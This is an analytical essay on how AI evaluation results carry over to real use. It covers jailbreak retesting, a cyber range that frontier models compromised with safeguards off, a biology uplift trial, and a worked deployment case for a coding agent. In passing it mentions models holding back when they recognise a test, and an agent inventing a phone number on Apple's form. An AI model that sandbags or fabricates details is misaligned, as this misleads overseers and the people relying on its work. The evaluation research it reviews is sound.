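To release a model safely, a developer needs to know that users can't get serious help with an attack, and much of the evidence for this comes from people who tried and failed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming to validate its improvements. Retesting shows whether the known jailbreaks still work. The new rounds can uncover others, but only those that OpenAI's automated attackers are good enough to find.

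OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but we can't easily convert a refusal rate into the chance that an attack will succeed. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who needed only one answer would get it within ten tries about 59% of the time. Someone who needed a long series of answers would succeed much less often. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so a person who keeps trying may face a more cautious model.

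Failures therefore can't bear all the weight that a release decision puts on them. They can bear more of it if the evaluators also have good evidence about elicitation, the effort they put into getting the model's best performance:

- The same team and scaffold succeeded on a similar task that the evaluators knew was solvable.
- Extra effort had stopped helping. A failure means little if scores were still rising with the token budget when the test ended.
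- The logs show that the model lacked the skill, and didn't just refuse, run out of tokens or send commands in the wrong format.
- The evaluators removed the model's safeguards and looked for signs that it had recognised the test and held back.
- A second team with different methods also failed.

Some tasks are too dangerous to test directly. For these, Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure. They acknowledge that the hard part is knowing which harmless tasks have the same structure.

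### The Zero Energy network

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier UK AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The models got an objective and no other guidance.

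Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

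These results are much more informative than a single jailbreak because UK AISI repeated the whole attack in one set-up. The calculation for 100 failures also works for successes, and 12 successes in 12 runs put the 95% *lower* limit on the success rate at about 78%. But all the runs were on one network, so they provide little evidence of how the rate varies between networks.

The two Astra models' successes also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures easier to interpret. If only Sol had been tested, nobody could have told whether the network was too hard for Sol or impossible to break into. The Astra models showed that it was possible, so Sol's failures are better evidence that Sol lacked the skill, at least with the scaffold and budget it had. Those failures alone would have been a poor reason to expect the network to withstand OpenAI's next model.

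AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, by routes nobody had planted. It adds that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. The evidence for these conclusions about what the models can do is good. Whether a criminal could do the same to a real company depends on how many of the test's conditions would also hold for the criminal.

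### Would a real attacker have the same conditions?

**Safeguards.** UK AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. A successful jailbreak might partly bypass them, and someone who stole the weights could probably go further. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attackers are combining hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. A reseller may hide who the customer is, but the model can still refuse. Open models are the greater worry in the long run, because their users control the whole set-up and no company can monitor them. The NCSC also says that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new, so the attacks don't yet look much like the original research that the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

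The network's computers had automated protection, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Many real companies have security staff who would have plenty of time to notice something in 15 hours, though they might not. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which red teams from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, broke into two real organisations. Only one detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that some attackers would in effect face no defenders.

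A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The 12 successes therefore don't show that the models could have completed the intended route. A real attacker with a stolen password might start from an equally good position, and real companies make configuration mistakes too. But a company that has locked down its internal access can't assume that the successes apply to it. Correcting the mistake and rerunning the test would show how much it mattered.

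Some other differences are harder to judge. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software updates predated September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or outdated systems. Users and outdated systems usually give an attacker more openings, while cloud services change the problem in ways the test didn't cover. The models also had less help than an attacker might have. Zorz reports that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and that the institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

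### Novices in a biology laboratory

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public uplift trial in biology. They randomly gave 153 novices either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, without the models' safety classifiers. The novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that represent steps in making a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

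Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So the result doesn't show that models are no help.

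There were signs of a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added later that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that models increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

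Voudouris and colleagues think that uplift results depend on the participants even more than on the AI. Random assignment balances skill between the groups, but the AI's effect can still depend on how skilled the participants are. In Cartwright's terms, knowing what to ask and recognising a bad answer are support factors, and the trial estimates the average effect for people about as good at both as these novices were.

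The participants' behaviour gives some support to this. Some hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. However, people who used the models more didn't do better on the one task with enough successes to check, so low use can't easily explain the result. Participants also rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows manual technique better than text does.

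The models share the blame. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the conversations and laboratory notebooks with colleagues. One task began with a choice that participants could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed for lack of manual skill. The notebooks showed that just 29 had actually used a combination and method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, about twice what the original count implied. (They may also have been the more able participants, so correct advice might not have helped the others as much.)

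Many of the wrong choices followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. A newer model could make up for some of what the novices lacked, so the share of the result due to the model rather than the participants would change even if the participants stayed the same. Researchers could randomise the model and the amount of training separately to test whether better models help trained and untrained people equally.

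The participants matter just as much in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study in which AI access made novices about four times as accurate. Of its 57 participants, ten had no science background and completed multiple written tasks each, while the 47 with a science background typically completed a single coding or agent task. The results on written tasks therefore depend heavily on ten people.

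### Should a test be harsher than reality?

Many safety evaluators want tests to give the attacker every advantage, because a model that fails with its safeguards off, unlimited time and no defenders should also fail under harder conditions. Critics of contrived tests answer that a success under such conditions may never happen elsewhere, and that it can cause alarm or lead a company to restrict a useful model for no good reason.

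When red-teamers get more help than a real attacker would have, their failure is more reassuring but their success is less worrying. A realistic test makes success more worrying and failure less reassuring, so an evaluator who can run only one of the two tests should consider whether missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm.

A failure in a harsh test carries over to real attackers only if the test was at least as favourable as their situation in *every* respect that matters. Zero Energy had no defenders, but it also had no human working alongside the model, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that a skilled person using Sol would fail. The biology trial removed the safety classifiers and supplied a laboratory, but its participants were novices with four hours of training in using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

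Voudouris and colleagues criticise contrived red-teaming, but they still recommend examining the bare model closely as well as testing the finished product. Safeguards can fail, just as the glass in their example can break inside its protective box if someone shakes the box hard enough. Testing the same model with and without its safeguards would show how much protection a company would lose if they failed.

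How realistic a test must be also depends on the decision it informs. A company can reasonably respond to Zero Energy by installing security updates faster, because the updates also help against human attackers. An insurer setting a premium needs to know how often such attacks would succeed against its customers, so it would need evidence from networks with defenders, users and the intended barriers in place.

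## A worked transfer argument for one deployment

An invented firm sells booking software to dental clinics and fixes about 100 bugs a month. It wants a coding agent to write the fixes and its own engineers to review them. The firm chose the agent, a particular model in a particular scaffold, because it passes 80% of the tasks in a public benchmark. Real companies also choose tools this way, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

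The firm wants to conclude that the agent will write an acceptable fix for most of the firm's bugs over the next three months, and that those fixes will work for the clinics. The 80% result supports this only with further premises, which the table groups roughly by Cartwright's four requirements.

| Premise | What would support it | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent really solved most of the benchmark's tasks | An audit finds few faulty tests and no leaked answers | The agent had seen the fixes before, or weak tests let incomplete fixes pass |
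| Whatever made the agent succeed there also works on the firm's code | The same agent does well on other companies' private code | Its success rate drops on unfamiliar code or in the firm's scaffold |
| The firm's bugs come with what the agent needs | Most reports explain how to reproduce the fault, and the agent can run the product's tests | Engineers usually have to phone the clinic first |
| A fix that passes tests is usually one the firm's engineers would accept | Engineers accept most passing fixes without knowing who wrote them | They reject many of them |
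| Accepted fixes reach the clinics and stop the fault | Clinics rarely report the same bug again | Reviewers approve faulty fixes |

### Public evidence on the premises

The score itself may be unsound. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of flawed tests and leaked training data, and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). After a later audit, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests failed correct fixes because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed incomplete fixes.

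The best models had reached 80.3% on those tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered answers could explain those passes. The firm therefore can't tell whether its agent's 80% is too high or too low. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. That second score would be a better starting point for the firm.

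Success on public code may also fail to carry over to private code. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and scaffold on 43 development tasks from mature company projects. Most scored between 52.1 and 78.1 for how fully they met the requirements, but the best combination met every requirement in only 14.0% of tasks. These tasks were probably harder than a typical bug fix. Newer versions of one scaffold raised the average score from 59.4 to 63.0 with the same model and tasks, so the firm should also check which scaffold version the evaluator used.

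As for support factors, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists features of company code that benchmarks may lack, including private dependencies, sparse tests, local conventions and incomplete requirements. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), which covers 14,922 agent runs, advises teams to compare a benchmark's tasks with changes they have already completed. Our firm could count how many of its recent bugs had clear steps to reproduce the fault and how many needed a conversation with a clinic.

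The size of the change matters as well. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott 2026), the median reference solution changes 471 lines, and the graders check conditions that a project's maintainers would insist on. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.3% with partial credit. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Pigott chose the tasks to be hard for current models, so these figures are weak evidence of how models handle small bugs.

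The best evidence on what counts as "fixed" is METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human fixes that the projects had already adopted, and METR's estimate allows for this.

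Raman and colleagues contrast healthcare with "sandboxable" fields such as coding, where they think tests represent deployment. METR's result is good evidence against that view, at least for agents up to late 2025. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, so a current agent that can respond to a reviewer's comments should do better. METR says the gap doesn't show a basic limit on what agents can do.

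Even acceptance is a weak sign that a fix works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers accepted 57% of them, usually quickly and without giving reasons. For three popular agents, the person who ran the agent also approved its work in 81–95% of accepted changes. If the firm lets the same engineer run the agent and approve its fixes, the acceptance rate will mostly reflect how much that engineer trusts the agent.

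### A trial on the firm's own bugs

The firm can avoid several of these uncertainties by testing the agent on the firm's own bugs. It picks 60 at random from those it closed in the past three months. For each one, it restores the code to its state before the fix, removes the later history, and gives the agent the original bug report. Engineers then review the agent's fix, which counts as a success if they accept it and the fault is gone.

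Suppose the agent succeeds on 42 of the 60 bugs, or 70%. A standard 95% interval for a success rate *p̂* from *n* tasks is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with *z* = 1.96. For 42 out of 60, it runs from about 57% to 80%. The benchmark's 80% is at the very edge of this range. A firm that would be happy with 50% can go ahead, while one that needs 75% can't yet decide. To get within five points either way, it would need about 320 bugs.

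METR's experience suggests that the firm should mix its own past fixes, unlabelled, with the agent's when the engineers review them. If the engineers accept only 85% of the firm's own fixes, some of the agent's failures probably reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing. The firm should also look at the results for each kind of bug separately. The 42 successes might be 32 out of 40 on the booking calendar and 10 out of 20 on billing. The agent would then be a good choice for the calendar and a doubtful one for billing, although its success rate on billing is very uncertain (about 30% to 70%).

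If the firm can't easily run its old code, it could score fixes against written criteria for each project without running any tests, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) proposes. On one benchmark, scores for only the fixes that had failed the tests ranked 15 systems in nearly the same order as their test results did. Such scores could help the firm choose between agents, but they can't replace the 70%, because the paper hasn't established that they measure how well a fix meets its requirements.

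The 70% applies to one agent, one kind of work and one way of reviewing it. Any of these changes would void it:

- The vendor updates the model or scaffold, or the firm changes the agent's instructions or tools.
- The firm gives the agent another product to work on, or asks it to build features.
- The mix of bugs shifts, for example towards billing.
- The firm changes its reviewers or what they accept.

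After an update, the firm can rerun the test on the same 60 bugs and add some recent ones. It should compare results bug by bug, because a new version could also fix 42 but fail on some that the old one fixed.

### When two sound results don't join up

The trial doesn't show what happens to the 18 bad fixes. The firm might rely on a separate study in which reviewers caught 90% of faulty changes, and multiply the two results. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why the product can be wrong even if both results are correct. It proposes a "projectibility audit", which records what each inference extends from and to, and checks whether each one ends where the next begins.

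The audit compares five things at every join: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. A study of reviewers who checked another agent's work has a different object. If one study counted code as faulty when it failed tests and the other when engineers rejected it, the outcomes differ, and someone has to supply evidence that connects them.

Two results can match on all five and still not combine. Let *B* be an agent's benchmark score, *D* the quality of its fix before review, and *Z* the quality of what the firm releases. Then

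$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

A review study usually reports *P*(*Z* | *D*), averaged over agents. This average can replace *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) only if the benchmark score gives no further information about what reviewers will catch. But a better agent may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Suppose 30% of an older agent's fixes are bad and reviewers catch 90% of those, so three bad fixes get through per 100 written. A newer agent produces only 10% bad fixes, but they look so plausible that reviewers catch only half, so five get through. If the firm had assumed reviewers still caught 90%, it would have expected one. To find the real figure, the firm should ask some engineers to review the agent's fixes under normal working conditions, then ask others to check thoroughly how many of the approved fixes are bad.

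Reynolds also distinguishes evidence that extends a benchmark result from evidence that replaces it. Our firm's trial replaces it. If 42 of 60 fixes are good, the firm can use that figure even if the benchmark is worthless. But the trial doesn't show whether the benchmark predicts anything. To find that out, the firm would have to run several agents with different benchmark scores on the same bugs. The benchmark is still useful for deciding which agents are worth trying.

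He recommends setting the standard of success in advance and allowing three verdicts: supported, defeated and unresolved. In his invented example, a law firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. For one type of request, one memo in 200 has a serious defect. That puts the upper limit on the rate of serious defects at 2.35%, so the claim that the system meets the standard is supported. For another type, 18 memos in 200 have serious defects, so the claim is defeated. When misleading cases are added to the search results, the first type has two defective memos in 200 and an upper limit of 3.11%, so the claim for those conditions is unresolved.

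The procedure is demanding, and Reynolds allows a lighter version for narrower uses, with a small check of past cases and then a period when the AI works alongside staff without affecting the outcome. Nobody has yet shown that people who carry out the audit make better decisions. For our firm, the most useful part of the audit is probably checking whether the review study and the trial concern the same thing, which takes about an hour.

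### What the reporting proposals add

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, such as reasoning, which cannot. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. For example, success on olympiad mathematics is decent evidence that a model can answer textbook algebra questions, but much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning. The claim "Our engineers will accept its fixes" concerns a criterion, so the firm can measure acceptance directly.

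Much of the information the firm would want about the benchmark isn't public. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines about 102,000 published results with details of the benchmarks and models, and marks what is missing. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

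A card can warn the firm that it doesn't know the token budget behind the 80%, but it can't fill the gap.

The "BenchmarkCards" that Raman and colleagues propose are closer to a transfer argument. (Evaluation Cards draws on a different format with the same name.) The benchmark's designers describe its assumptions once, and each user then records whether those assumptions hold locally. On our firm's card, the designers might write that software tests decide whether a fix counts, and the firm would answer that its engineers decide. Raman and colleagues propose that users first test the assumptions about inputs, because a few samples are often enough, and then those about human decisions and outcomes, which may need a trial. They haven't tested whether the cards improve decisions.

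None of this covers the steps after acceptance very well. The most relevant proposal for those steps is the open-world evaluation, a long, realistic task that researchers run once or a few times and study closely. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a failing of the agent, which had lost track of its login details.

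The logs and the finished app showed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the app had a sound switch that did nothing. Apple approved the app anyway, so acceptance was a poor check on quality here too. One run can't give a success rate, but our firm could still follow two or three bugs from a clinic's complaint to the updated product. It might discover, for example, that its release process needs a password the agent doesn't have.

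### Making the deployment more like the test

So far the firm has treated its own working conditions as fixed. It could instead change them, as Cartwright suggests when she advises building well-shielded arrangements where control matters. Raman and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, where a reminder system could bring patients' decisions closer to the model's advice, so that an assumption behind the test becomes true.

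The firm could give the agent only bugs that affect one part of the code, are clearly reported, and have a test that currently fails. It could keep the scaffold version fixed, run the agent on an isolated copy of the code with no customer data, and reject any change above a certain size. The agent's conditions would then be much closer to the benchmark's, and mistakes would do less damage.

Narrow tasks don't guarantee good results, though. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that worked only on failing tests. Automatic checks removed weak fixes before any engineer saw them. Over three months, engineers still accepted only 25.5% of the nearly 1,600 changes the agent proposed. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but this result is a good reason for the firm to run a new trial under the restrictions rather than assume the benchmark's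 80% now applies.

The restrictions also cost something. Suppose only 40 of the firm's 100 monthly bugs qualify, and the agent fixes 85% of those, compared with 70% of all bugs. The firm gets 34 good fixes and six bad ones, instead of 70 good and 30 bad. If each good fix saves three hours of work and each bad one costs *c* hours, the two policies are equally good when

$$70 \times 3 - 30c = 34 \times 3 - 6c,$$

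which gives *c* = 4.5. If reviewers can usually reject a bad fix in half an hour, the firm should use the agent on everything. If bad fixes often reach the clinics and cost days of work, it should keep the restrictions. The calculation leaves out the time needed to write a failing test for each bug, and for some bugs that is most of the work. The firm could also restrict the agent only for billing, where mistakes are expensive and its record is worse.

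Someone then has to check that the arrangement still works. Suppose the firm reviews 20 fixes a week and investigates whenever engineers accept fewer than ten. If the true acceptance rate stays at 70%, this gives a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the rate drops to 50%, it triggers an investigation in about 41% of weeks, so the firm would usually detect the drop within a month. The rule would miss a shift to less careful reviewing, because careless reviewers accept more fixes. So the firm also needs to track how often clinics report the same bug again, and to have a second engineer recheck a few accepted fixes.

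### Is the list of relevant factors endless?

Critics could object that the firm will never finish its list of things that might matter. The agent might do worse on code written by a former employee, or on reports translated from German. Earman and colleagues raised the same problem about "other things being equal", and Reynolds concedes that no audit can guarantee someone has thought of every important difference.

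Random sampling takes care of much of this. If a tenth of the firm's bugs involve the former employee's code, about a tenth of a random sample will too, whether or not anyone thought of that factor. The 70% therefore reflects that factor and all the others in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The firm needs a list of factors mainly to predict what will happen when something changes, and then it can start with whatever has changed.

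Sampling helps much less with rare disasters. Even if none of the 60 fixes would have deleted patient records, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such fixes is about 5%, or around 60 a year at this firm. No trial of a practical size could rule out an unacceptable rate. Against such disasters, the firm has to rely on restricted permissions, backups and a quick way to undo a release, which protect it against causes nobody listed.

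### Are there too many uses to argue case by case?

General-purpose models have millions of users, and nobody will write a transfer argument for each user. Most users don't need one. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email, for example, can read the draft before sending it. Our firm's trial might take 30 to 60 hours of engineers' time, which is reasonable for a tool that will handle more than 1,000 bugs a year but excessive for one that will handle ten.

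Firms can also share parts of the argument. If several booking companies find that agents do badly on billing code, the next one can test that first. Raman and colleagues suggest a public database that records trials and which assumptions held in which fields. They also argue that stating assumptions is more necessary because people who use the same model for very different work won't all assume the same things. This seems right, although a firm that borrows another firm's result still needs some reason to think its own code is similar.

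The objection is strongest for developers, who have to decide whether to release a model before most of its uses exist. They can't sample a clinic's bugs, and the clinic's supplier can't inspect the developer's training data. Reynolds would make developers responsible for evidence about the uses they advertise and for telling customers when the model changes, while the firms that deploy it would be responsible for what only they can observe. This division is sensible for a bug-fixing agent but works less well for misuse, because attackers won't run trials and report the results.
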